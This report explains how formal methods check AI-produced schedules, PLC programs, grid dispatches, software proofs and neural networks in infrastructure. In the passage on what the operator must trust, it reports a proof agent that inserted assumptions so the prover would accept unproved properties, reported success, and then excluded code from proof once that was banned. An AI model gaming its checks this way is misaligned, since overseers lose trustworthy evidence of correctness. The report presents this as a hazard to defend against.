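| Scenarios from Claude | Signalling engineer | The simulator refuses to load the scenario |
| Violations that the solver reports | B specialist and signalling engineer | The fault lies in the rule, not the track data |

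The review was still under way in July 2026. CLEARSY planned to publish later how many items were accepted, rejected or reworked, and how long each rule took to review. Without those figures, nobody can tell how many wrong rules get past the solver, or whether AI drafting saves time once review is included. The results may also depend on the model. Customers' data would have to stay on private computers, where CLEARSY expects to use weaker models than Claude, and mistakes by those models could add to the reviewers' work.

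### When AI writes both the answer and the rules

In ValidAItion, the solver and the reviewers are independent of Claude. An operator loses much of the protection this provides if one AI writes both a control program and the properties it must satisfy. The same misreading can then affect both, as happened with the PLC program that waited for a receipt signal before releasing its workpiece. Asking a second model to write the properties may help, but two models can easily read an ambiguous sentence the same way.

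The specification needs a human reviewer who works from the original requirement. The reviewer should write down several concrete cases and the correct verdict for each before looking at the AI's rules or explanation, because a clear explanation of a misreading is persuasive. Running the cases against the rules then shows where the AI's interpretation differs from the reviewer's.

Researchers are trying to make this kind of review quicker. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Microsoft Research, 2026) surveys ways to use AI to turn informal requests into requirements that a machine can check. Lahiri starts from the problem that only the user knows what they meant. For example, "remove duplicates" could mean turning the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 2, 3, 4 or into 1, 3, 4. Similarly, an infrastructure instruction to "keep one pump in reserve" could mean that one pump must always be idle, or only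 that one must be able to start.

A system called TiCoder looks for such ambiguities by generating several candidate programs and finding inputs on which they disagree. It shows the user an input with a possible output and asks whether the output is right. The user answers yes, no or undefined, and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. The study was small and used short programming exercises, but the method should suit control engineers, who may find it easier to judge a specific situation than a page of logic. The system could ask them, "The tank is at 61 per cent, and the valve has received the command to open but has not confirmed it. May the pump start?"

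Lahiri also describes a way to measure the quality of a specification before anybody writes the program. Testers take example inputs with correct outputs and check that the specification accepts them all. They then alter the outputs and count how many of the altered versions it rejects. Suppose the water company takes 20 good pumping schedules and alters each in five ways. If its rules reject 85 of the 100 altered schedules, an engineer should look at the other 15. Some may be acceptable alternatives, but the rest reveal missing rules. The result depends on the alterations, which need to resemble mistakes that people or AI systems make.

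Automatic tests of this kind can find mistakes that experts miss. In one of Lahiri's examples, a program had to list the elements that two collections have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification that every element in the result must appear in both collections, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but an empty list satisfies it. It should also have required the result to include every shared element. Control rules often have the same weakness. A timetable with no trains satisfies every headway rule, and a program that never starts the pump satisfies a rule against running it with the valve closed. Safety rules therefore need to be paired with rules that require the system to do its job.

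AI can also propose properties that people did not think of, though the results so far are modest. In tests on real faults from large Java projects, conditions written by language models caught one in eight, including some that an established tool had missed. Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones probably do better. But the operator would still have to decide which proposed properties it wants.

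A specification can also be correct in every detail and still miss the purpose of the task. CLEARSY gives the example of a training exercise in which drivers lose radio contact and have to continue with the Override button. On a line where trains aren't controlled by radio, this exercise would be useless even if all the track data satisfied the rules.

### How far proofs reach into the physical world

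Even a specification that captures the engineers' intentions refers to a model of the plant. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that this severely limits what proofs can do, because they apply to systems of symbols and AI systems act in a world that nobody can fully describe in symbols. Dickson mainly criticizes *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and a 2023 paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, which proposed machines with proofs that they cannot cause certain kinds of harm.

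As an example of what formal methods achieve today, Dickson gives the computer that helped land NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure. The guarantee did not cover the landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from about 50 to 40 per cent.

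Dickson adds that the most serious threats from AI are too complex to model and that nobody could collect the necessary data. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless might require simulating the human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Dickson therefore expects guarantees, at best, about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

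Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, answered these points in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model that allows for a range of possibilities does not need complete data about the starting conditions, and that engineers can leave out most of the fine detail. Google DeepMind, for example, trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber on the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. This is stronger evidence that simple models can be useful than that they can support guarantees because, as Ammann acknowledges, nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error. She recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as electrical grids, not for chatbots.

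Omohundro replied in the comments under the same post that engineers do not have to prove things about arbitrary systems, because they can design systems that are easy to reason about. Chip designers already do this by following rules that make a circuit's behaviour predictable. For DNA machines, he proposed that the machine only check whether a sequence is on an approved list. A safety board would still have to decide which sequences to approve, but the machine's specification would be simple. He also thinks proofs will become necessary, because powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit any weakness that a proof has not ruled out.

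Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was drafted but declined to sign the paper. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that the scheme only moves the problem, since somebody now has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. In a comment on Ammann's post, he called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible, and argued that anybody who had a guarantee would not need a runtime monitor. The argument about monitors is weak, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor can detect when they fail. His objection to overapproximations is more serious, since a model that allows for everything may rule out every action.

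### Which objections matter for a pump or a railway

Several of these objections are much weaker for a bounded infrastructure task. The five-metre rule requires the positions of the balises but no knowledge of human biology. A distance between two balises is far easier to define than harm, so the task is less affected by Young's argument, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, that attempts to make AI safe by specifying correct behaviour face fundamental as well as practical limits. A railway that only wants to check its own track data also has little reason to worry about Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that advocates use narrow, closed domains to show that the approach is feasible and general AI to show that it is important.

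The model can still differ from reality. If a crew installs two balises 4 metres apart but the database records 6, the data will satisfy the rule, and only a measurement on the track can reveal the mistake.

Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. ARIA treats this as an open problem, especially when one organisation has to rely on another's proof. *ESBMC-Arduino* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a high-level alarm for a water tank. A sensor gives readings from 0 to 1,023. The program multiplies the reading by 100, scales the result to a percentage and sounds the alarm at 80 per cent. With 32-bit integers, a model checker proved that the alarm always sounds when it should.

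But many cheap Arduino boards use 16-bit integers, which cannot exceed 32,767. At a reading of 898, the tank is about 88 per cent full, and the multiplication gives 89,800. That is too large for the board, so the number wraps around like an old car's mileage counter:

89,800 − 65,536 = 24,264, which the program scales to about 23 per cent.

The alarm cannot sound at any water level, because the product can never exceed 32,767 and the calculated percentage therefore can never exceed about 32. Filling the tank once with the real board connected would reveal the fault, so a proof does not remove the need to test the actual device.

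Dantas and colleagues then looked for such faults in 123 real PLC programs. When they set the integer size to 16 bits but put no limits on the inputs, the tool reported 54 programs as unsafe. All 54 were false alarms that depended on impossible sensor readings, such as −32,764. Once the researchers limited the inputs to the sensor's real range, the tool reported no faults. It proved 32 programs safe, and its results for the other 91 were inconclusive.

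Faults of this kind therefore seem to be rare, at least in these programs, which consist mostly of on/off and timer logic. They can occur when a program multiplies a sensor reading by about 33 or more, adds up many readings or squares one. The experiment also shows that a poor model can cause both kinds of error, an unsafe acceptance in the alarm and false rejections in the 54 programs. Even the improved model assumes that every whole-number input is a sensor reading between 0 and 1,023, and somebody must check that assumption. If an input came from a network and could be negative, the limit could hide a fault.

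Hatfield-Dodds's worry about useless overapproximations is one that an operator can test with arithmetic. The water company's tank has to finish the night with between 500 and 3,000 cubic metres. If the company fixes the amount of pumping in advance, a safe amount exists only when the highest and lowest possible demand differ by no more than

3,000 − 500 = 2,500 cubic metres.

The forecast range of 1,530 to 2,070 spans only 540, so the company has plenty of schedules to choose from. If it also allows for a burst main that could lose up to 2,500 cubic metres overnight, the range grows to 3,040 and the checker has to reject every schedule. The company can still use the checker if it records "no burst main" as an assumption and handles bursts separately, for example with an alarm on unusually high flow. But it has to think of the burst main before it can know that it needs the alarm, and Hatfield-Dodds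 recommends this kind of direct thinking about threats.

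## Checking each AI output before it is used

Once the water company has a specification it trusts, it can put a checker between the AI and the pumps. The AI proposes a schedule, the checker tests it against the specification, and the schedule reaches the pumps only if it passes. The AI's confidence and explanation do not affect the result.

Checking each output works best when answers are hard to find and easy to check, as with the railway timetable. A grid operator deciding which of 40 generators to run in a given hour has 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, about a trillion. Checking one combination takes a power-flow calculation for the intact network and another for each line that might fail.

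A control program is harder to check because it has to behave correctly for every possible sequence of sensor readings. A model checker searches through those sequences itself, which can take too long. With a proof assistant, the AI has to supply a proof along with the program. Finding the proof may take days, but the proof assistant only has to confirm that each step follows from the ones before.

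### A dispatch that balances and still fails

Suppose a small grid has three buses, joined in a triangle by three lines of equal reactance (opposition to alternating current). Customers at bus 3 use 150 MW, and buses 1 and 2 have generators. The AI proposes 120 MW from bus 1 and 30 MW from bus 2. Supply equals demand, so the plan looks right.

But nobody can choose which line the power takes. Power from bus 1 can reach bus 3 directly or by a detour through bus 2, which has twice the reactance. Two thirds therefore flows directly and one third takes the detour. Power from bus 2 divides in the same way, so line 1–3 carries

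⅔ × 120 + ⅓ × 30 = 90 MW.

Its limit is 85 MW, and the checker rejects the plan. Moving 15 MW of generation from bus 1 to bus 2 solves the problem. With 105 MW and 45 MW, line 1–3 carries 70 + 15 = 85 MW, line 2–3 carries the other 65, and the plan passes. (This simplified calculation ignores losses and voltages. A full power-flow solver includes them and might find a plan with no margin slightly over the limit.)

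If line 1–3 fails, line 2–3 is the only remaining line into bus 3 and must carry all 150 MW, although it is rated for 100 MW. It may soon disconnect too and black out bus 3. Grid engineers normally require a network to survive the loss of any single component, which they call the N−1 rule. A specification that omits this rule accepts an insecure state, even though every calculation in the check is correct.

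Even with the rule added, the AI's task has no solution. However generation is split between the two generators, line 2–3 still has to carry 150 MW after the failure. If line 2–3 fails instead, line 1–3 has to carry 150 MW, but its limit is 85 MW. The checker would reject every dispatch, and the AI could keep proposing new ones indefinitely. The operator needs a measure outside the AI's choices, such as 65 MW of generation at bus 3, which would reduce the power coming in to 85 MW. A solver that can prove no acceptable dispatch exists would therefore be more useful here than a checker that only rejects dispatches one by one.

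Shamseldein's agent for grid connection requests includes an N−1 stage. This stage first requires voltages within 5 per cent of nominal and lines within their normal ratings. Then it removes components one at a time and applies looser emergency limits of 10 per cent for voltage deviation and 110 per cent for thermal loading. Results close to a limit get a third verdict, "borderline". The plan with 105 and 45 MW would be borderline because it uses all of line 1–3's capacity.

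By default, the N−1 stage fails a project only if it causes new failures. If the loss of one line would already load another to 115 per cent, a project that raised that load to 140 per cent could still pass, unless the operator turned on an optional test for whether existing failures get worse. The default is reasonable for deciding which problems a new project has caused, but not for deciding whether the grid is secure.

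### Accept, reject, time-out and "not applicable"

A checker can return four kinds of result, and the operator should decide in advance what to do after each.

| Result | Meaning | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The output meets the specification, given the plant model | Uses exactly that output, while the data behind the check are still current |
| Reject | The output breaks at least one rule | Returns the violation to the AI for a fixed number of attempts, then uses the fallback |
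| Time-out or "unknown" | The checker reached no conclusion | Treats the output as rejected, or tries a longer run or another checker |
| Not applicable | The rule had nothing to test, or the tool cannot handle this kind of output | Finds another check or keeps the existing procedure |

The limit on attempts matters because no checker covers everything. Suppose 20 per cent of an AI's proposals are good, one in 1,000 is unsafe but slips through a gap in the rules, and the checker rejects the rest. With a single attempt, the chance of an unsafe acceptance is 0.1 per cent. If the AI keeps trying until something passes, the chance rises to

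0.001 / (0.2 + 0.001) ≈ 0.5 per cent.

If 90 per cent of the AI's proposals were good, the figure would be only 0.11 per cent. This calculation assumes independent attempts. An AI that uses the error messages to adjust its answer may find a good solution sooner, but it may also find the gap sooner.

A time-out in a power-flow solver is hard to interpret. The solver works by repeated approximation, and if the numbers never settle, the cause may be a poor starting guess or a network that has no workable operating state. Rojas and colleagues think the most damaging error an agent can make about a solver's status is to report such a run as a successful optimum. They recommend "safe failure", in which the system reports that the check failed and gives no numbers.

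### Solvers around grid agents

For numerical tasks, the checker can be built from software that grid engineers already use. Rojas and colleagues compare the solution with the physical limits. They also compare each number in the AI's report with the solver's output, since a model can run the right calculation and then misquote the result. If the solver finds 90 MW on line 1–3 and the report gives 80 MW, the report fails the check.

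A test of the approach covered 20 days of electric-car charging at a site with a 50 kW limit. When GPT-4o wrote the schedules, it left an average of 209 kWh of requested energy undelivered, compared with 28 kWh for the best possible schedule, and its average peak load was 77 kW. Its schedules cost less, at $95 against $101, because they delivered less energy. When the same model passed the request to an optimiser, the results matched the best schedule on all 20 days. The model and optimiser together took about 30 seconds, while the optimiser alone took less than one, so the AI is worth adding only if people need to make requests in ordinary language.

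In another experiment, an agent based on GPT-4o had to search for solutions itself. It received 39 test cases on networks of 14 to 57 buses, and most of the cases had faults such as overloaded lines. The agent could change generation, disconnect customers or switch lines, and it reran the power-flow solver to see the effect. It removed every violation in 17 cases, while a version with one attempt and no solver did so in 3. On the largest network, the agent succeeded in only 3 of 13 cases.

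GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably repair more. Its failures were still detectable, as they should be in a useful system. The researchers counted the remaining violations by running the solver on the final network, so an unrepaired network couldn't pass as repaired. An operator would have known which 22 cases still needed a person.

### Model checkers for PLC programs

Suppose a tank has a fill valve and a drain valve, and the PLC must never command both to open at once. A language model writes two rules, which the PLC applies in order on every scan:

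fill command = fill button pressed AND drain valve not open

drain command = drain button pressed AND fill valve not open

Switches on the valves indicate whether the valves are open. An engineer tests the program by pressing one button, waiting for the valve to move, and then pressing the other button. The program correctly blocks the second request each time.

A model checker allows every input to take any value on any scan, and it soon returns a counterexample. If somebody presses both buttons while both valves are closed, neither switch reports an open valve, so both commands turn on in the same scan. Adding "AND fill command off" to the second rule fixes this, because the PLC has already calculated the fill command by the time it reaches that line.

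Some tools prove that the repaired program is safe on every future scan using k-induction. They first check that the property holds for the first k scans. Then they check that whenever the property has held for k scans in a row, it also holds on the next. Here the proof is short, because the second rule turns the drain command off whenever the fill command is on. By contrast, a search limited to 100 scans covers only one second if the PLC scans every 10 milliseconds, so it will never reach a fault that appears when a ten-second timer expires.

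PLCverif, the tool from CERN, can't directly read ladder diagrams, which draw a program as a circuit of switches and coils. According to *ESBMC-PLC+*, ladder diagrams make up over 60 per cent of installed PLC programs in North American and Japanese manufacturing. *ESBMC-PLC*, a companion paper by the same researchers, describes a model checker that can read ladder diagrams. On 241 versions of benchmark programs, it gave no wrong verdicts and proved 127 safe. When the researchers first converted the same programs to C with a standard compiler, the same engine proved only 2 safe. A time-out may therefore be due more to the form in which the tool receives the program than to a fault in the program.

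The tool also found a fault in an example program that ships with a commercial PLC. The program is meant to switch on a stairwell light when either of two buttons is pressed. The circuit looks sensible on the drawing, but the buttons never work. One instruction switches the light on, and the next reads the new value and switches it off again within the same scan.

The tool does not support many real programs. Of 413 ladder programs that the researchers collected from GitHub, it accepted 115 and refused the rest. It is right to refuse them, because with an approximate translation it would test a different program without warning. But an operator should find out how many of its own programs a tool accepts before building a procedure around it. The tool also works less well on properties that depend on a long history, such as "lock the pump out after three failed starts". In tests on programs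 of this kind, it found the faulty versions but could not prove any of the correct ones safe.

A second model checker can help when the first is inconclusive. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) report in *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification* that nuXmv, one of the tools PLCverif can use, settled two programs that ESBMC-PLC had left as "unknown". On programs with timers, however, *ESBMC-PLC+* was 400 to 2,000 times as fast as nuXmv's main method for unbounded proofs, which reached the two-minute time limit on some of these programs.

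Dantas and colleagues also found that checking only the obvious property can miss sabotage. Two public collections contain malicious versions of tank-control programs. In every malicious version, the attacker had left the valve rules unchanged and added an infinite loop that would freeze the PLC as soon as a certain sensor value arrived. All of them would have passed a check of the valve interlock, so the checker also has to prove that every scan finishes.

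### Proof assistants for AI-written software

Control systems also depend on general software, such as operating systems and software for encrypted connections. This software is usually too complicated for a model checker to search exhaustively, so engineers use proof assistants. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* reports that the whole seL4 kernel project took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools, and estimates that repeating it would take less than ten. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that the proof alone took 20 person-years, or half a person-day per line of code.

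AI has made it far easier to prove that software meets its specification. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes using AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), Philipp had agents write and verify security software, including the encryption method FrodoKEM. *SafeJIT* (2026) covers an engine that translates programs into machine code while they run.

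| Software | Result of the proof | Human effort |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | The C code of the kernel meets its specification | About 20 person-years |
| xv6, 2026 | The compiled kernel keeps its internal rules, even after power failures | Two researchers over 102 days, and under $3,000 in AI subscriptions |
| FrodoKEM, 2026 | The code has no run-time errors such as overflows | About six hours of supervision, against six weeks for a junior developer |
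| SafeJIT, 2026 | The engine and the code it generates access memory safely | One researcher over four weeks |

If both xv6 researchers worked on the project every day, they spent 204 person-days on 6,657 lines of code, or 0.03 person-days per line. That is about a sixteenth of the figure for seL4. However, the two projects proved different things about different kernels, and the xv6 team could use tools that did not exist in 2009. The xv6 researchers are also experts, and the detailed instructions they gave the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Philipp estimates that AI reduced the human effort of supervision 20 to 40 times, but bases this on one comparison. The exact ratio is uncertain, but the effort has clearly fallen by a large factor.

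The work saved on maintenance may matter even more to infrastructure operators, who have to keep software patched for decades. One new feature had taken the seL4 team about a person-year, whereas Kaashoek and Zeldovich used an agent to update their proof for 26 new versions of xv6. The typical update took 35 minutes, and the slowest took 12.2 hours. Most of these changes were small, so a major new feature would take longer.

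The work on xv6 also uncovered 11 bugs, including one in the code that starts the computer. That code had always worked because the developers tested xv6 on an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware, and the emulator starts with a certain memory setting switched on. The hardware specification leaves that setting off, so the kernel would have failed on a computer that followed the specification. More testing on the same emulator would never have revealed the bug.

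The main theorem about xv6 guarantees, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages, no matter how the processor cores share the work or when the power fails. It does not guarantee that the system prints anything, or that one program cannot spy on another. A control system also needs a guarantee that it will respond, since a controller that stops responding can be as dangerous as one that gives a wrong command.

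Agents can now also complete large sets of proofs without human help. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 up to thirty attempts at each theorem and returned the proof assistant's error message after every failure. The model proved all 4,257 theorems in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that do several things at once. It also proved all 318 theorems in another library, where earlier AI systems had proved barely one in eight. Both libraries are public, so the model may have seen human proofs of the same theorems in training. No such proofs would exist for a new control system, so xv6 is the better guide to what an operator could expect.

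Industry is adopting these methods too. A presentation by the Lean proof assistant project (2026) quotes Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one person who used AI agents to build a verified system in five weeks, from the application down to the chip design. It cautions that AI has reduced the effort needed to produce proofs but not, by itself, the effort needed to trust them.

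### What the operator still has to trust

For xv6, the proof assistant checks the almost 1.3 million lines of proof that agents wrote, so people don't have to read them. People still have to review what the main theorem means, which depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions and another 21,000 lines that model the processor. They also have to trust several links between the theorem and the running machine.

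The first thing to check is the checker's own code. Donaldson describes how researchers found fifty bugs in Frama-C, a well-known tool for analysing C programs, by feeding it randomly generated code. He looks for such bugs himself, but is not fully convinced that they pose much danger in practice. Comparing the results of two independent checkers is still a sensible precaution. In one such comparison, ESBMC-PLC and PLCverif, which run different engines, agreed on all 207 program versions.

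The AI must also be unable to weaken the check. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some properties of an encryption program, it inserted statements that made the prover assume them, and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began excluding parts of the code from proof instead. Human review caught both. Kan and colleagues automated this kind of review. Their system blocks any edit that marks a proof as finished without finishing it, and confirms that the agent has not dropped or altered the theorem. An operator should keep the specification and the checker's settings where the AI cannot edit them.

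The translation into the checker's language can also introduce errors. If a tool misreads one switch in a ladder diagram, it will verify the wrong program. The ESBMC-PLC paper tests for this by comparing one scan of each translated program with one scan of the C code from an independent compiler. The comparison was possible for 104 of the GitHub programs, and all 104 matched. The tool is still known to silently drop one kind of jump instruction. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a translation error in their own project when they moved it to Lean. The official processor model has conditions of the form "A and B" where B should be skipped if A is false, but the Lean version carried out both.

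A compiler can introduce errors into code that has been proved correct. Philipp's proofs cover source code, but the computer runs machine code produced by an unverified compiler. The first seL4 proof had the same gap. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues state that they assumed the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. Their later paper, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, includes a proof that the compiled kernel matches the C code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoided the problem by proving their theorem directly about the compiled file, so a compiler error would have made the proof fail.

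Verified programs also rely on unverified software. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested a verified version of the compression program zlib with random inputs and found a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers can often exploit. The fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software the program ran on.

The hardware may also differ from its model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests on an emulator and two real processor designs, and found 35 differences from their model. Most were harmless. In one serious case, the researchers had assumed that a disk completes requests in the order it receives them, but the emulated disk sometimes reordered them. They corrected the model and redid the affected proofs. Testing also exposed an error in Philipp's team's work on the remote-access protocol SSH. An agent had swapped two fields in the calculation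 of the encryption keys, and the code passed every proof because no property covered their order. The error appeared when the first encrypted message to an independent SSH program failed.

Finally, the equipment has to execute exactly what the checker accepted. To catch later edits to a PLC program, the checker can record a digital fingerprint of the accepted file, and the loading software can refuse any file whose fingerprint differs. On the three-bus grid, the control system should take the figures of 105 and 45 MW from the checker's record, because an AI that retypes them could make a mistake. The record also needs an expiry time. If a line trips two minutes after the check, the plan needs a new check, even though its numbers haven't changed.

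## Proving limits on a neural network before it is deployed

Engineers can try to prove once, before installing a neural network, that its outputs will always stay within limits. This is useful because some networks must act too quickly for a separate check of each output, and in collision avoidance, rejecting a bad output is also unsafe. A grid planner may also want to know a network's worst possible error before buying it or using it to screen a hundred thousand demand scenarios in one night.

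Let f be the trained network, X the region of inputs that matters, such as all sensor readings in the normal range, and F the set of acceptable outputs. The question is whether

f(x) lies in F for every x in X.

### A network with two neurons

Most such proofs concern networks built from ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A very small network has two of them:

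y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are readings from two sensors, each between 0 and 1, and the specification says that y must never exceed 1.5.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which calculates a range of possible values at each step of the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1. The second ReLU has the same range, so their sum, y, is given a range of 0 to 2. This does not prove the limit of 1.5, although no input breaks it. The range is too wide because interval arithmetic doesn't account for the fact that the two ReLUs can't both be positive.

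Splitting the problem into two cases recovers that fact. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU is zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ ≥ x₁, the first ReLU is zero and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the true maximum is 1 and the limit of 1.5 holds.

Programs called verifiers automate both steps. Pushing bounds through the network is bound propagation, and splitting the problem wherever the bounds are too loose is branch and bound. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading verifier improves on plain intervals by using straight lines as bounds. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line ½z + ½. Adding the lines for the two ReLUs gives

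y ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + ½ + ½(x₂ − x₁) + ½ = 1.

The inputs cancel, and the limit follows without splitting. In larger networks the lines fit less closely and the gaps add up over many layers, so the verifier usually has to split. A graphics processor can compute bounds for tens of thousands of pieces at once.

### "Unsafe" and "not proved"

If the limit were 0.8 instead of 1.5, the inputs 1 and 0 would violate it, because they give y = 1. An engineer could confirm the violation by running the network on those inputs. For the limit of 1.5, interval arithmetic without a split produces neither a proof nor a counterexample.

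Alpha-beta-CROWN has three possible results: "verified", "falsified" and "unknown". It first searches quickly for a counterexample, adjusting the inputs step by step to push the output towards violating the limit. If that fails, it computes bounds on the output in one pass, and if those are inconclusive, it splits the problem into smaller cases. Splitting would normally settle the question given unlimited time, but the verifier has a time limit and may stop with the result still "unknown".

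If the verification result is "falsified", engineers have to retrain the network or reconsider the requirement. An "unknown" result is not evidence of a fault, and engineers can respond by allowing more time, verifying a smaller input region, or training a network that is easier to verify.

Verification can run out of time because each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰.

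### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known test for neural network verification comes from ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft computers had enough memory for it. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

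Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered this insufficient for a neural network, because the network could give a wrong answer between any two tested points. Their verifier delayed splitting ReLUs into active and inactive cases for as long as possible. After it had split about a tenth of them, the bounds on the network's variables often determined which case applied to each of the others.

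The verifier checked ten properties, several of them on dozens of networks, for a total of 171 checks. It proved the property in 130 checks, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on five. For 42 networks, for example, it proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead.

Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 broke the same rule, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The networks strongly tended to repeat their previous advice, and Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, so the rule was stricter than necessary. The last counterexample showed a real fault, in which a network departed from the original table, as simulations had also suggested. The remedy was to retrain that network.

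Checking the first property took about four and a half days of computing. In the 2026 annual competition for verifiers, each ACAS Xu check had a limit of 116 seconds (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

These properties concern single pieces of advice and do not establish that the two aircraft will miss each other. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified safety in this broader sense for two open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. It used reachability analysis, which starts from a set of possible positions, works out all the advice the network could give and all the positions that could follow, and repeats. Both systems are simplified stand-ins for the real equipment.

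### Networks that replace a power-flow optimiser

AC optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest dispatch that meets demand within the grid's limits. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the solution for test grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. The networks are small, with three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons.

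One design predicts the generator settings and leaves the rest to a power-flow solver, which makes it 40 to 140 times as fast as a conventional optimiser. The other predicts the voltage at every bus, then uses simple formulas to calculate the currents and generator outputs. It is between 6,780 and 60,397 times as fast as the conventional optimiser.

The region to verify contained every combination of demands in which each load is between 60 and 100 per cent of its nominal value. A verifier can confirm only that a violation stays below a given threshold, so the researchers repeatedly halved the range of possible thresholds. If the verifier proved that no violation exceeds 4, for example, they would try 2 next. If it couldn't prove 2 in the time available, they would try 3. The result is the lowest threshold that the verifier proved.

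That figure is an upper bound on the worst possible violation, and the worst violation found in testing is a lower bound. For the voltage-predicting design on the 793-bus grid, the gap between the two bounds was very large. The figures below are in "per unit", where 1 means the nominal voltage or a fixed reference amount of power.

| Limit | Training | Worst violation in 5,000 tests | Proved upper bound |
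|---|---|---|---|
| Bus voltage | Ordinary | 0.01 | 53.0 |
| Bus voltage | With worst-case penalties | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Generator active power | Ordinary | 0.75 | 3,820 |
| Generator active power | With worst-case penalties | 0.76 | 4.66 |
| Generator reactive power | Ordinary | 0.39 | 3,559 |
| Generator reactive power | With worst-case penalties | 0.54 | 6.72 |

After ordinary training, the worst voltage violation could be anything from 1 per cent of the nominal voltage to 53 times the nominal voltage, which is too wide a range to be a useful guarantee. Much of the gap probably comes from loose bounds, but the tests also covered milder conditions than the verified region does. The tests used demands that tend to rise and fall together, as they do in a cold spell, while the region also includes cases such as a town at 60 per cent of its nominal demand next to one at 100 per cent. An operator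 who could justify ruling out such patterns would have a smaller region to verify.

The worst-case penalties build verification into training. At regular intervals, a fast form of bound propagation estimates the worst violation anywhere in the region, and the network is then trained to reduce both that estimate and the ordinary prediction errors. This lowered the proved bound on voltage by a factor of about 150.

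In the tests, adding the penalties raised the worst voltage violation from 0.01 to 0.05 and lowered the average match between predicted and actual demand at individual loads from 89.5 to 84.9 per cent for active power. Training also took 42 per cent longer. The penalties clearly made it easier to prove limits on the network, but it is uncertain whether they made the network safer, because nobody knows how bad the original network's true worst case was.

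The improved bound of 0.35 is still too high for a grid that must stay within about 5 per cent of its nominal voltage, and Giraud and colleagues accept that it may have to fall further before wide use. Results were stronger on smaller grids. With the penalties, the verifier proved that the voltage-predicting network for the 57-bus grid never overloads a line anywhere in the region. On the 118-bus grid, the bound on generator voltage violations fell to zero for the design that predicts generator settings.

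Other parts were hard to verify. When a network predicts only the generator settings, the power-flow solver computes the line flows and the remaining voltages, so the verifier has no fixed formula to push bounds through. For the voltage-predicting networks that were trained in the ordinary way, the bounds on generator power grew so large that verification was impractical. Time limits of 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the two larger ones made this worse.

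Verifying a narrower range of demand helped only the networks that predict generator settings. Nearly all their violations disappeared as the range shrank towards a single point. The bounds for the networks that predict voltages stayed large even for very narrow ranges, because the formulas for power multiply uncertain quantities together.

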